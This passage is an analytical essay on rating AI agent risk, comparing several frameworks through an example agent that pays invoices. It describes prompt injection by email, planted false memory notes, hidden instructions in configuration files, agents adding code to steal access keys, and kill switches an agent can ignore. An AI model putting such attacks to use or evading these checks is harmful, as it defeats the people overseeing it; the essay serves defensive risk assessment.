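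Huang also objects to the name "No agency" because even a read-only agent decides what to look up and how to combine the results, which could expose private information. That danger is real, but AWS describes Scope 1 agents as following predefined steps, so they make fewer of these decisions than Huang assumes.

In AWS's defence, the matrix is a way to choose controls, and a company can put an awkward case in the higher scope. The fraud agent would then get some controls it doesn't need, which wastes money but is fairly safe. AWS also recommends starting in Scope 1 or 2 and moving up as confidence grows. If companies add permissions and independence at the same pace, most of their agents will fit the matrix.

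Still, AWS is not consistent about what the scopes measure. On its product page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS bases the scopes on agency and human oversight, but on its security blog it presents them as a way to match controls to a system's "autonomy level". A team that knows only an agent's scope number would have to guess how much the agent's permissions contributed to it.

Huang's replacement is a grid with three rows (read-only, write-only, and read-and-write) and three columns for how independently the agent works. Huang labels the columns "agency level", but they correspond to what AWS calls autonomy, so "agency" means nearly opposite things in the two schemes. The invoice agent would be in the read-and-write row and the middle column, which is for agents that need a person only for high-risk operations.

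A framework with two axes still needs a way to weigh them against each other. Huang scores the row and the column from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the scores. The fraud agent gets 1 × 3 = 3, and a write-only agent that needs approval gets 2 × 1 = 2. The formula therefore ranks the fraud agent as riskier, but Huang describes it as the less risky of the two because it can't change anything.

The two properties also need different safeguards. AWS recommends boundaries and permission systems for agency, and oversight and behavioural controls for autonomy. Companies seem to be loosening oversight faster than they define permissions. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only about a quarter chose defining what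 an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio thinks organisations put this off until they understand the agent better, and then rarely do it.

### Risk and autonomy in deployed agents

If riskier agents were nearly always more autonomous, a company could rate autonomy alone. Anthropic examined how risk and autonomy were related in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message.

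Claude, Anthropic's own model, scored each call from 1 to 10 on risk and on autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it seems to be working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters with the highest average risk or autonomy.

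| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Adding hidden code to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

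Most actions were low in risk, while autonomy varied widely. Only a few clusters were high in both. Anthropic plotted the clusters but didn't publish a correlation coefficient, so the data don't show exactly how strongly risk and autonomy are related. Still, the examples show that ranking by autonomy alone can go badly wrong, because it would put meeting reminders well above moving reactive chemicals.

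About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% of the calls seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked some of the ratings by hand, Claude's ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes rated a person as involved when there was none. On the other hand, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see. Involvement was lower for harder work, at 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

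The risk scores deserve more caution, because Anthropic uses them to compare actions and doesn't treat a single score as a precise measurement. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data. They also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and they believe many of the attempts to steal data were security evaluations. The sample comes from one provider, nearly half of it is software engineering, and agents that make long series of calls count for more than agents that finish in a few. Clusters that came from only a few customers were too small to appear.

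For an agent like the one that pays invoices, the biggest problem is probably that Claude scored each call separately. A payment of 1,000 euros looks minor, and its score wouldn't reflect the total paid over a day. This may partly explain why trading cryptocurrency got a risk score of only 2.2, although Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

The study also doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. People may let agents act unsupervised mainly where errors do little harm, as with meeting reminders, and watch them closely around medical records. High autonomy would then go with low risk in the data, even if removing supervision from the medical agent would make it much more dangerous. The study therefore gives a company good reason not to use autonomy as a stand-in for risk, but it doesn't justify dropping the autonomy rating.

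More autonomy doesn't always add much risk. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs its user's approval to do so. A safety test run without a user would flag only the Level 5 agent. But if the Level 4 agent's user can unlock the same behaviour with a single click, the two agents are about equally risky.

### Setting autonomy for each kind of action

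Even with separate ratings for autonomy and privilege, the invoice agent is awkward to rate, because it reads email freely but needs approval for large payments. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) deals with this by giving each kind of action its own autonomy level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already set separate levels for the stages of a task, such as analysis and decision, but Zeltser divides by what the agent has permission to do: read, write, send, spend or delete.

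There are five levels. At L0 a person does the work. At L1 the AI drafts or recommends and a person acts. At L2 the AI acts after a person approves. At L3 it acts alone within set limits and a person handles exceptions. At L4 it acts alone and a person audits the results. In a shorter version for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser calls the move from L2 to L3 the biggest jump, because L3 is the first level at which the AI can act without someone approving each action.

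One of Zeltser's sample entries is an agent that cleans up a company's firewall rules. It has L4 for reading rules, L3 for disabling rules unused for 90 days, because it can re-enable them, and only L2 for deleting rules. The two agents that were hard to classify with AWS's matrix are also easy to describe this way. The fraud agent has L4 for reading and no permission to write, and the agent that needs approval for its changes has L2 for writing.

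A change counts as writing rather than deleting only if the agent can undo all of it, in the same system and with the permissions it already has. Zeltser doesn't count restoring from a backup as undoing a change, because a team could then reclassify a dangerous action as safe by adding a backup, and the backup might fail when the team needed it.

Zeltser wrote the guide for security teams but notes that the same table can cover an agent that pays invoices. Anyone can email the invoice agent, which exposes it to prompt injection. For agents that read untrusted material, Zeltser would keep every kind of action that is costly or hard to reverse at L2 or lower, or else set tighter limits on it. The invoice agent might look like this before and after applying that rule, with no entry for deletion because it deletes nothing.

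| Kind of action | What the agent does | Now | With Zeltser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens the mailbox and the accounting database | L4 | L4, but only for invoices, orders and supplier records |
| Write | Keeps notes on suppliers | L4, if someone audits the notes | L3: can add notes but can't change bank details |
| Send | Nothing, as staff write to suppliers | L0 | L0 |
| Spend | Pays up to 5,000 euros alone and asks above that | L3 | L2, or L3 with tighter limits |

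Moving all payments to L2 would mean 320 approvals a day. At one minute each, they would take five hours and 20 minutes, and the approver would probably stop reading carefully well before the end. Zeltser, in *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, advises budgeting for these hours, expecting approvers to trust the AI too readily, and having someone recheck a sample of what they approve.

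Tighter limits would add less work for staff. The company could let the agent pay without approval only into bank accounts that staff have already verified. If one payment in 20 goes to a new or changed account, staff would have 16 extra payments to approve each day. The company could also cap the agent's daily total at 400,000 euros, which wouldn't interfere with an ordinary day but would reduce the most it could send without approval from 1.6 million euros. A verified supplier could still send the same bill twice and get paid for both.

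This approach replaces each agent's single autonomy rating with as many as five, so a company with 300 agents could have up to 1,500 levels to set and keep up to date. Zeltser also warns that few of the products agents connect to can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run without it. If the company's payment service can't do this, and no manual check can make up for it, Zeltser would lower the agent to a level the company can enforce.

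The result is also a set of levels for each agent, so a company that wants one tier per agent still has to decide which level to use. Reading is at L4 in all four of Zeltser's sample entries, so taking the highest level would put all four agents at the top of the scale, including one that drafts answers to customers' security questionnaires but can't send them.

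## Defining blast radius, reversibility, speed, persistence and control

Autonomy and privilege describe what an agent may do and when it has to ask. The cost of a bad day also depends on how fast the agent works, how long it keeps going before someone stops it, and how much of the damage people can undo. A rough worst-case estimate multiplies these together:

loss = actions per hour × hours until stopped × harm per action × share not recoverable

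If every payment the invoice agent makes in a day goes wrong, the loss is 40 × 8 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 160,000 euros. The table shows the effect of changing one factor.

| Situation | Actions per hour | Hours until stopped | Harm per action (euros) | Share not recoverable | Loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as it works now | 40 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
| Staff check every hour | 40 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
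| The payment service allows 10 payments an hour | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| A false supplier note survives restarts for three working days | 40 | 24 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 480,000 |

In the last row, staff stop the agent every evening, recover half the day's money and restart the agent in the morning without finding the false note in its memory. This case is extreme because it assumes the note misdirects every payment, so the note would have to give the same new bank account for every supplier. A false note about one supplier would misdirect only that supplier's payments.

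Halving any factor halves the loss, so the company can work on whichever is cheapest to change. In this example, hourly checks reduce the loss more than the cap does, and the agent can still pay all 320 of the day's invoices. Under the cap it would pay only 80 and leave 240 for staff. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes rate limits and budget caps as two in a series of nested barriers around an agent, and notes that tighter barriers reduce both the damage an agent can do and the work it can do.

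Four of the five axes fit into the estimate fairly easily. Speed is mostly the number of actions per hour, and reversibility is mostly how much people can get back. Control shortens the time until someone stops the agent, and persistence can lengthen it. Blast radius is harder to place. If an assessor measures it as the 320,000 euros that leave the account on an ordinary day, that figure already depends on the agent's speed and the timing of the evening check, so rating speed and control separately would count them twice.

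### Blast radius

Some definitions of blast radius measure what an agent can reach, others measure how much harm it could do there, and many mix the two. Liu and colleagues use three levels: a single user or small scope, a team or department, and the whole enterprise or the public. The invoice agent probably belongs at the middle level because its mistakes affect the accounts department, although an assessor worried about the company being able to pay wages could justify the top level. Ghosh and colleagues base blast radius on how sensitive the data are and how much the agent can act on. An agent that handles bank details and moves money would probably rate high on both.

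*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as everything that one mistake or compromise can reach without new authorisation. A security team could measure this more directly by listing the agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, along with any services that will act on its behalf. The list includes anything the agent can reach, even if its instructions warn against using it.

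Under this definition, the invoice agent's blast radius includes the whole bank balance, because the 5,000-euro limit applies to each payment separately and the agent can keep making payments without a new authorisation. Only its speed and the evening check limit how much money leaves in a day. If the agent's credential also gives access to the backups of the accounting database, they are inside the blast radius too, and staff can't count on them for recovery.

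Others express reach as a number. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes methods that draw a graph of permissions and count every resource an agent can get to. *MemSentry* (2026), which concerns attacks on an agent's memory, counts the components named in a planted memory entry and all those connected to them, then divides by the total number of components. If the company has 60 systems and a planted entry can affect three of them, the result is 5%. This calculation counts every system equally, so the result would be 5% whether or not the three included the payment service.

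*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, proposes a Blast Radius Index that adds up stolen data, changed files and escalated privileges, with weights that sum to 1. The index suits an agent that writes code. But an invoice agent could pay 320 forged invoices without stealing data, changing files or escalating its privileges, so it might well score zero.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) treats blast radius as a budget. Each resource has a value between 0 and 1, and the system deducts from the agent's budget before every action. An agent can give a sub-agent no more than a part of its remaining budget, which limits the damage an attacker can do by taking over the sub-agent. This closes the gap in the 5,000-euro limit, but the guarantee depends on how well someone has valued the resources. Because the budget is a safeguard as well as a measurement, a company that rates blast radius by the remaining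 budget is rating residual risk.

To avoid counting speed twice, the company could limit blast radius to the systems the agent can reach and the most harm a single action can do. For the invoice agent, that maximum harm is 5,000 euros, five times the average payment used in the estimate. Either the maximum or the average is defensible for a worst case, but the company has to use the same measure for every agent.

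### Reversibility

The same command can be reversible in some cases and irreversible in others. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier can refund the money or deduct it from the next bill. But if it pays a fraudster, the fraudster may have moved the money before anyone checks the payment. The invoice agent is rated "partially reversible", which is an average over these cases.

Several recent papers divide reversibility into finer categories. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates reversible actions from "compensatable" ones, which a further action can offset, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation. It classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) has a similar list but adds a category for actions that people can pause. A payment can move between these categories. Staff can stop it while the bank's cancellation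 window is open, but after that they depend on the recipient's goodwill.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends judging an undo by its consequences rather than by whether the command worked. Restoring an old version of a file doesn't withdraw software that customers have already downloaded, and cancelling a tool call doesn't delete data that someone has copied. IMDA similarly contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

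Undoing an action can also do harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of restoring a file from a saved copy and wiping out a colleague's later changes. It proposes five classes, R0 to R4, based on what recovery each tool is declared to offer. By default, its software asks for confirmation before actions in classes R2 to R4 and leaves the existing rules in place for R0 and R1. The classes don't replace a rating of severity or permission. This is sensible, because a company that can recover all its lost money may still fail if that takes a month.

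The loss estimate needs reversibility expressed as the share of the harm that can be undone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, calculates this share by multiplying the chance that someone detects the harm in time by the chance that they can then repair it. If staff notice every wrong payment and get half the money back, they recover 50%. If they notice only 80% of the wrong payments and get half of that money back, they recover 40%, and the loss on the worst ordinary day rises from 160,000 to 192,000 euros.

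By this definition, better detection makes the agent more reversible, so reversibility and control overlap. The share also depends on what went wrong. Nagaraj and Lee expect it to fall during an attack, because a capable attacker hides the evidence and tries to move faster than the people repairing the damage. If the company calculates its recovery rate from honest mistakes, the rate will be too high for fraud.

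### Multiplying autonomy, reversibility and blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee propose that companies keep a register of their agents and assign tiers by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. They start from banks' formula for expected loan losses, which multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the loan the bank would lose, and the amount outstanding. For agents, they multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity after recovery, and the blast radius.

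Autonomy, defined as the number of steps an agent takes between human checkpoints, affects the probability of harm. If each of *T* steps has a probability *h* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Suppose one payment in a thousand goes to the wrong account. If staff check after 320 payments, there is a 27% chance that at least one has been misdirected. If they check hourly, after 40 payments, the chance is 4%.

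Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles this probability when *h* is small, but their formula gives somewhat less than double. Going from 320 payments to 640 raises the probability from 27% to 47%. More autonomy still means more risk, but each additional step adds slightly less than the one before.

They define blast radius as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars an action can reach. They include permissions the agent holds but doesn't normally use, because an attacker may use them. An assessor who watches the invoice agent on an ordinary day would miss these. If it has permission to change suppliers' bank details, that permission counts even if the agent has never used it.

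Nagaraj and Lee also show that multiplying separate averages can understate expected loss, because one attack may make harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the blast radius larger at the same time. In their simulation of customer service agents, multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true average is $1,775. Attackers were active in only 3% of sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%. They chose all the inputs for illustration, so the factor of about two is not an estimate for real agents, but multiplying averages should still understate the loss wherever one attack can worsen several factors.

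It also applies to the worst-case estimate of 160,000 euros, which is based on ordinary payments and recovery. An attacker would ask for 5,000 euros each time and move the money quickly. If staff then recovered only a tenth, the loss would be 40 × 8 × 5,000 × 0.9 = 1.44 million euros, nine times as much, even though the agent and its permissions would be the same.

### When detection and recovery cannot be enough

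The paper's most interesting result for classifying agents is a theorem about irreversible harms. Nagaraj and Lee consider an agent acceptable only if its average loss over the worst 1% of sessions (its expected shortfall) stays below a limit, which is $2,500 in their example.

They divide losses into two kinds. Recoverable losses shrink towards zero as the company adds review and recovery. Catastrophic losses are irreversible and have a minimum size, $50,000 in the example. By assumption, only prevention reduces them. Prevention means making the action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent the required permission.

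The theorem says that without prevention, the average over the worst 1% of sessions can't fall below this floor:

floor = minimum catastrophic loss × (probability of a catastrophe ÷ 1%)

If the probability is above 1%, the floor is the minimum catastrophic loss. When the floor exceeds the company's limit, no amount of detection and recovery can make the agent acceptable.

Suppose review and recovery remove every recoverable loss. The catastrophes remain, because by assumption neither measure affects them. In the example, the probability of a catastrophe is just under 0.6% per session, so catastrophes make up just under 60% of the worst 1% of sessions. Each costs at least $50,000, so the average loss across that worst 1% is at least about $29,700, nearly 12 times the limit. In the simulation the average was $147,979, because most catastrophes cost well over the minimum.

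The theorem's conclusion that review and recovery can't make catastrophic losses acceptable follows largely from its assumption that they can't reduce those losses. The theorem also provides a quick calculation that a company can do before it builds anything, using only the size and probability of the catastrophe.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption is open to question. If reviewers can block a share of the catastrophic actions, the floor falls by the same share. In Nagaraj and Lee's earlier simulation, reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they look at. If reviewers stopped 90% of all catastrophic actions, the floor would be about $2,970, still above the limit. They would have to stop about 92% before the floor no longer ruled the agent out, and about 98% to bring the simulated average down to the limit, and few companies could be confident of rates that high.

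With other numbers, review may be enough. Suppose forged invoices make the invoice agent send at least 100,000 euros that nobody can recover on one day in 500, and the company tolerates an average loss of 10,000 euros over its worst 1% of days. The floor is 100,000 × (0.2% ÷ 1%) = 20,000 euros, so the evening check and the recovery procedure can't be enough. If a person has to approve payments to new accounts and spots six forgeries in ten, the floor falls to 8,000 euros, which is below the company's limit. This doesn't prove the agent is acceptable, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

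Nagaraj and Lee extend the result to monitoring while an agent runs, where they assume that the catastrophic action takes no time, so a monitor can't react before it is over. This assumption fits an instant bank transfer, but not a payment service that holds transfers for an hour while staff review the queue. Adding such a delay may be easier than removing the agent's permission to pay.

The line between prevention and review is also less clear than the theorem requires. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if a company moves an irreversible action to a separate process that doesn't involve the agent. For example, having a clerk enter payments to new accounts directly with the bank would be prevention, but having the clerk approve the same payments after the agent has prepared them would be review. The separate process protects the company if an attacker takes over the agent, but a clerk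 who believes a forged invoice will send the money in both cases.

The theorem is a good reason not to let low ratings on other axes average out an "irreversible" rating. But it applies only when the irreversible harm is large and likely enough to exceed the company's limit. For example, an agent that sends internal newsletters can't unsend them, but it doesn't need to be redesigned for that reason.

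### Speed

None of the seven frameworks compared earlier scores speed separately, although IMDA and others warn about it. OWASP, for example, describes an attack in which an agent repeatedly calls a resource-intensive tool until the system runs out of capacity.

ARC's "temporal coupling" axis concerns how actions compound, although its name suggests speed. Liu and colleagues rate independent actions as low, chains of actions that can set off a domino effect as medium, and continuous feedback loops as high. If each invoice is independent of the others, the invoice agent rates low whether it makes 40 payments an hour or 400. An agent that adjusts stock orders once a week in response to its own earlier orders would rate high.

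One likely reason for the gap is that frameworks treat speed as something to limit rather than assess. Ghosh and colleagues include rate limits among the policies that a supervising agent passes to the others, and Nagaraj and Lee list them as a containment measure. But setting a useful rate limit requires knowing what rate is too fast, which depends on the people watching.

Nagaraj and Lee require that the time to detect a problem plus the time to react be shorter than the time the agent needs to leave its safe limits. Suppose the company can bear an unrecoverable loss of 50,000 euros. At 40 payments an hour, with half the money recoverable, a fault costs 20,000 euros an hour and reaches that limit in two and a half hours. Suppose also that staff need 30 minutes to stop the agent after noticing a problem. The table uses the longest possible wait for a check.

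| Payments per hour | Time until the loss reaches 50,000 euros | Hourly check (1.5 hours to stop) | End-of-day check (8.5 hours to stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | In time | In time |
| 40 | 2.5 hours | In time | Too late |
| 400 | 15 minutes | Too late | Too late |

Measured this way, 40 payments an hour is slow enough for a company that checks every hour but too fast for one that checks every evening. This makes the speed rating more useful but ties it to control, since a change in staff hours can change the rating.

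More human checks may not solve the problem for the fastest agents. IMDA warns that asking people to watch agents continuously leads to alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. A reviewer would have nine seconds per payment at 400 payments an hour, so the company would need to slow the agent down or have software check the payments.

Fixed times are also predictable. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the schedule affects both the longest gap between checks and how easily an attacker can guess when they happen. An attacker who knows that staff check at five o'clock will send forged invoices first thing in the morning. Checking at random times during the day would take away that advantage without adding any work.

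### Persistence

Persistence can refer to an agent's memory, to credentials that stay valid, or to a process that never stops running. Each can make a fault last longer, but the remedies differ.

OWASP and Liu and colleagues consider only memory when rating persistence, so neither rating would change if the invoice agent also held a permanent payment credential. OWASP's separate identity factor wouldn't account for the credential either, because an agent with one fixed service account scores zero on that factor. But a fixed account may be an ideal target for an attacker who wants to steal a credential and use it for months.

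What an agent remembers may matter more than how long it remembers it. *MemSentry* gives each memory entry a risk score based on its type.

| Type of memory entry | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Preference or schedule | 0.05 |
| Operational fact | 0.10 |
| Change to what the agent trusts | 0.70 |
| Override of a policy | 0.80 |
| Instruction that takes effect under a set condition | 0.85 |
| Claim of authority | 0.90 |

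This is more informative than rating all long-term memory as high, but it can underrate a harmful note. A note telling the agent to trust every message from a certain address would probably score 0.70. The false note that a supplier has changed banks could score only 0.10 because it looks like an operational fact, even though it would lead the agent to pay a thief. For an agent that makes payments, bank details should probably have their own category.

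Deleting a false note is easy once someone has found it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which people can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which they can reverse only in part. Deleting the note stops further wrong payments but doesn't reverse the earlier ones. The note can also be hard to find. In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, someone feeds a marketing agent harmless-looking instructions over several weeks until it publishes an article with malicious links. Restoring the previous day's memory wouldn't help, because most of the instructions would still be there.

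The 480,000-euro figure for the three-day note also assumes that staff recover half the money every evening. If the wrong payments looked normal and nobody noticed them until the third evening, the money from the first two days might be gone. The company would then lose 320,000 euros on each of those days and 160,000 on the third, or 800,000 in total.

If an attacker steals the agent's credential, restarting the agent or switching it off won't stop them. They can make payments without the agent, and faster than its 40 an hour. A cap of 10 payments an hour would still protect the company if the payment service enforced it, but not if only the agent's own software did. Cancelling the credential stops the attacker, and credentials that expire daily limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

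If the agent ran day and night with one check every 24 hours, the worst-case loss would be 40 × 24 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 480,000 euros, the same as for the false note, but here the company needs a night check or a timer. An assessor who writes only "persistence: high" doesn't tell the next reader which problem the agent has.

A practical definition of persistence is how long harm can continue after someone restarts the agent or switches it off. Memory and credentials count, but continuous running doesn't, because switching the agent off ends it and the estimate already includes the extra hours before anyone looks.

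### What the estimate leaves out

The worst-case estimate doesn't include probability, so it can't show whether a loss of 160,000 euros is likely once a year or once a century. It also leaves out the effects of the agent's errors on other systems. IMDA gives the example of a wrong stock figure that leads later steps in a supply chain to order far too much or too little. Errors in the invoice agent's records might similarly distort a cash forecast that another agent uses to decide when the company should borrow. The estimate for the invoice agent wouldn't include any extra interest the company paid as a result.

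When agents can affect one another, the number of further failures each failure causes is crucial. In one of the models Nagaraj and Lee use, if each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, a single initial failure leads to two in total. If the average is 0.9, it leads to ten, and at 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Since nobody can measure this number well for real agents, a company might do better to list the systems that act on an agent's output without checking it.

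Agents built on the same AI model may also fail together. In another simulation, Nagaraj and Lee compared fleets of 256 agents. The reserve needed to cover losses at the 99% level was $153 per agent when failures were independent and $782 when the agents shared a model. Adding up estimates for individual agents won't show this difference, because each estimate is the same in both fleets.

An estimate in money misses some kinds of harm. If the invoice agent forwarded its mailbox to a stranger, every payment might still be correct and the estimate would be zero. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no exchange rate between exposed customer records, dollars and rule breaches is defensible, so they keep a separate limit for each kind of harm. The company could do the same, with one limit for money and another for the number of people whose data the agent could expose. It would then need two ratings for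 blast radius and probably two for reversibility, since staff can sometimes recover money but can't undo a disclosure.

### Control as a risk or a response

Control here means the ways people can watch, limit, stop or correct an agent. It is the most disputed of the five axes, even without counting ARC's "control authority", which refers to an agent's power over other agents. These controls are mostly safeguards, so rating them alongside speed and blast radius mixes inherent risk with residual risk.

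If the team responsible for the invoice agent promises hourly checks, the estimated loss falls from 160,000 to 20,000 euros and the agent might move to a lower tier. The checks could stop when two people go on holiday, without any change to the agent that would prompt a review of its tier.

Controls other than the 5,000-euro limit also overlap with other axes. IMDA describes controls in general as limits on an agent's action-space and autonomy, so an assessor who has rated privilege and autonomy has already counted many of the safeguards.

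Leaving control out doesn't work well either, because the size of the loss depends on when somebody stops the agent. Even the inherent loss of 320,000 euros relies on a safeguard, since it stops growing when staff check in the evening. If nobody looked until a supplier complained ten working days later, the loss would be 3.2 million euros, and with no controls at all it would be limited only by the money in the account.

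Control depends partly on how easy a task is to check. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, asked whether a person could realistically review each step, which is different from asking whether anyone does. A clerk can compare a payment with an order in a minute, but judging whether an agent negotiated well with a supplier might take an afternoon and a second opinion. Hiring more reviewers would help, but it wouldn't make the negotiation as easy to check as the payment.

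The same goes for agents from outside providers. If a company can switch off one agent itself but has to call a vendor to switch off another, the two carry different risks even when their permissions are identical.

It therefore makes sense to include control but define it narrowly, as the share of faults people notice and the time they need to notice a fault and stop the agent. The 5,000-euro approval limit then belongs under autonomy and the end-of-day check under control, so neither is counted twice. For the inherent rating, the company can assume the same basic check for every agent, such as one look a day, and record how hard the task is to review. It can enter the actual safeguards in a separate residual rating, much as OWASP adjusts for mitigations.

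Ghosh and colleagues still have a good reason to include detection maturity as an axis, because they are deciding which risks to work on first. A risk that nobody can yet detect deserves attention even if another risk would do slightly more damage. That reason doesn't apply to a company choosing which safeguards to require.

Any rating that includes control should be based on tests rather than a list of safeguards. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before an agent goes live, and tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. The company could also send its invoice agent a harmless false invoice and time how long staff take to notice and stop it. OWASP warns that some kill switches rely on software commands that an agent can ignore, so the tests should include a switch that works even if the agent ignores commands.

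Nagaraj and Lee show that when monitors share a blind spot, adding more of them doesn't improve detection there. Two clerks who both compare payments with the accounting database will both approve a forged account number if an attacker has changed the database. Calling the supplier on a number from an old contract would help more than adding a third clerk who checks the same database.

Nagaraj and Lee also recommend monitoring what an agent attempts as well as what it achieves, because a working safeguard can hide evidence of an attack. If the payment service blocks 30 transfers to unknown accounts in one morning, staff who look only at completed payments will find nothing wrong.

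## Deciding whether a new axis is worth adding

We could now reasonably rate the invoice agent on seven axes, and reasonably split blast radius and reversibility into two axes each, for a total of nine. Each step made sense, and lists of twelve axes come about in the same way. If rating one more axis takes an assessor ten minutes per agent, a company with 300 agents spends another 50 hours each time it assesses them all.

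### Why lists grow

Sometimes maintainers split an axis because it mixes two things. In the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to score the severity of a software flaw, the "attack complexity" metric used to cover both the effort of getting past defences and the conditions a target has to meet before an attack can work. *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes how version 4.0 divided the metric into attack complexity and attack requirements.

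The same version dropped "scope", a metric for whether damage spreads beyond the flawed system. Assessors now rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the flawed system and once for the other systems it can affect. OWASP considers this the most significant change for agents, because a compromised agent often spreads damage to other systems. The two changes increased the number of basic metrics from eight to eleven. Huang's argument for splitting AWS's four scopes into two axes also started from a single scale that combined two things.

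New technology also brings properties that older lists don't cover. An agent skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, with instructions and tools that an agent can load. In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) note that CVSS has no metric for how easily text can hijack an agent's instructions, or for how much more dangerous a skill becomes when an agent combines it with others. They added a separate score with five axes: those two, plus data sensitivity, irreversibility and blast radius.

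The new score captures risk that CVSS misses in skills that expose data. In a set of skills the researchers had already labelled, these skills averaged 1.8 out of 10 (low) on CVSS, while their average ratings on the five new axes give a score of 5.1 (medium). A language model supplied the ratings for both scores, so different assessors don't explain the gap.

Incidents can also lengthen a list of risk factors. In March 2025, Pillar Security disclosed an attack that used invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants. Liu and colleagues based ARC's 20 risk factors for coding assistants on disclosed incidents, including this one. The list has separate entries for the configuration-file backdoor and for invisible characters, although in this attack they were a single technique.

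Frameworks can also gain axes through consultation. IMDA added two factors after feedback from companies and kept all eight of the old ones. The companies probably asked for these particular factors, though that is an inference. A company that rents its agent from a vendor has a reason to comment on vendors, but hardly anyone has a reason to ask for a factor to be removed.

A list of axes may also grow because it has to serve several decisions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, rates attribution because an insurer has to settle who is responsible for a loss. In finance, the paper gives attribution a weight of 0.50 and blast radius 0.20. None of the seven frameworks compared earlier has an attribution axis. A company choosing safeguards could do without one, but a list meant for both the company and its insurer would need it.

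There is less evidence that this has lengthened published lists. Liu and colleagues want organisations to use ARC when they buy software, and they plan to add procurement risks, which fits the pattern. But OWASP offers AIVSS for audits, risk registers and release decisions, and the AIVSS list has stayed at ten factors. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* keeps the same axes in every domain and changes their weights, which takes less work than adding new ones.

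The remaining cause is entirely an inference. Adding an axis takes its author little work, and removing one is usually nobody's job. The author writes a row in a table, while assessors elsewhere spend the 50 hours. Leaving out an axis that later matters in an accident is embarrassing, but nobody gets into trouble for keeping a useless one. Liu and colleagues plan to add multi-agent systems, procurement, external exposure and tailoring to particular industries in future versions of ARC, and they mention no removals.

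People who actively maintain a list of axes do sometimes remove one. CVSS 4.0 dropped remediation level and report confidence, two metrics that described the current threat. OWASP also dropped a factor when it added one, perhaps because its formula has room for only ten.

### Four tests for a proposed axis

None of these causes makes an axis good or bad. Four questions are more useful for deciding:

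1. Does the axis separate two agents that the existing axes rate alike but that need different safeguards?
2. Does it vary independently of the other axes?
3. Can an assessor observe it before the agent goes live?
4. Would a different rating change a decision?

Speed passes all four tests for the invoice agent's company. An increase from 40 payments an hour to 400 can leave the agent's ARC ratings unchanged, but it calls for different safeguards. The company can change the speed without changing the agent's permissions. If the payment service enforces a cap, an assessor can read the maximum speed from the settings before launch. The rating also helps the company decide whether an end-of-day check is enough. The case for adding speed is weaker if the company measures it against how often staff check the payments, because the axis then overlaps with control.

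The evidence so far is weaker for opacity, one of OWASP's ten factors, which measures how hard it is to trace why an agent acted. Opacity gets the full score in all ten of OWASP's example scenarios. Removing it and averaging the other nine factors leaves the scenarios in the same order. Only manipulation of an agent's goals changes severity band, falling from 7.1 (high) to 6.8 (medium).

Opacity doesn't separate any of OWASP's examples, but it raises all their scores slightly, enough in one case to change the label. The factor may still be useful to a company where only some agents have complete, traceable logs, because the rubric gives those agents a zero. Opacity wouldn't vary in a company whose agents all run on the same model with the same logging.

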